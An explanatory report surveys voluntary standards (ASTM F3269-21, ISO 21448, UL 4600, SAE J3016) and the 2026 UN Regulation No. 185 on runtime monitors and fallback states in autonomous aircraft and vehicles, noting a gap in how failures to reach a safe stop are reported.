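Most of the detailed requirements for monitors are in voluntary standards, which bind a company only if a regulator, a customer or the company itself adopts them.

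F3269-21 is the most specific about runtime monitors. It covers unmanned aircraft with functions that ordinary aviation methods can't certify, including learned policies. ASTM still lists it as active. In its text, "shall" marks what a designer must do to comply and "should" marks a recommendation:

| Designers must | Designers should |
|---|---|
| Detect and handle failures of the monitor, switch and fallback | Consider whether the fallbacks will be available |
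| Measure and address delays from the sensor to the end of the recovery | Choose safety margins so that the monitor acts in time |
| Prevent harmful jolts when control changes hands | Prevent frequent switching |
| Use the system only where both a monitor and a fallback work | Set a threshold with an acceptable false alarm rate |

The requirement to detect failures doesn't name a method or a maximum detection time, so a daily self-test and a heartbeat every tenth of a second could both satisfy it. The designer has to derive the limits from a safety assessment of the aircraft.

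ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also called ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise because a function is inadequate. For example, a monitor might fail to recognise a van in low sun even if every component works as designed. The guidance also covers activities while vehicles are in operation. ISO has listed the document as due for revision since October 2025.

UL 4600 applies to autonomous vehicles and other products that work without human supervision. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), it centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use. The scope text in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and says design teams are expected to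 add to the standard's lists of topics. A company therefore can't show that its degraded modes are safe just by covering every listed topic.

SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, also defines the usual term for the end of a fallback, "minimal risk condition". This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. J3016 is a vocabulary, so it doesn't require any car to reach this state.

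### Binding rules

On June 24, 2026, the vehicle regulation forum of UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, adopted UN Regulation No. 185, the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and it binds manufacturers who seek approval in countries that apply it. The forum also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a framework for its signatories. Countries such as the United States still need their own rules to give it legal force.

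The new rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the vehicle, and to monitor and report how the vehicle performs on the road (UN News, 2026). The rules depend more on the safety case and this reporting than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to the session reports in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). A manufacturer would therefore have to argue in its safety case that the car responds safely to a degraded monitor.

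Regulators can also impose a binding rule on a specific monitor after an incident, as the European Aviation Safety Agency did with the fuel computers of aircraft like G-VATL.

The UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue. In April 2026, before the vote, SAE's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) proposed changes to the section on reporting failures to reach it. According to the rationale, the text did not require a report if a vehicle reached this state in an unsafe place, or if conflicts occurred on the way. The regulation also did not define an unsafe place to stop. Under that wording, a car that stopped in a fast lane because its monitor had failed could count as having successfully completed its fallback.
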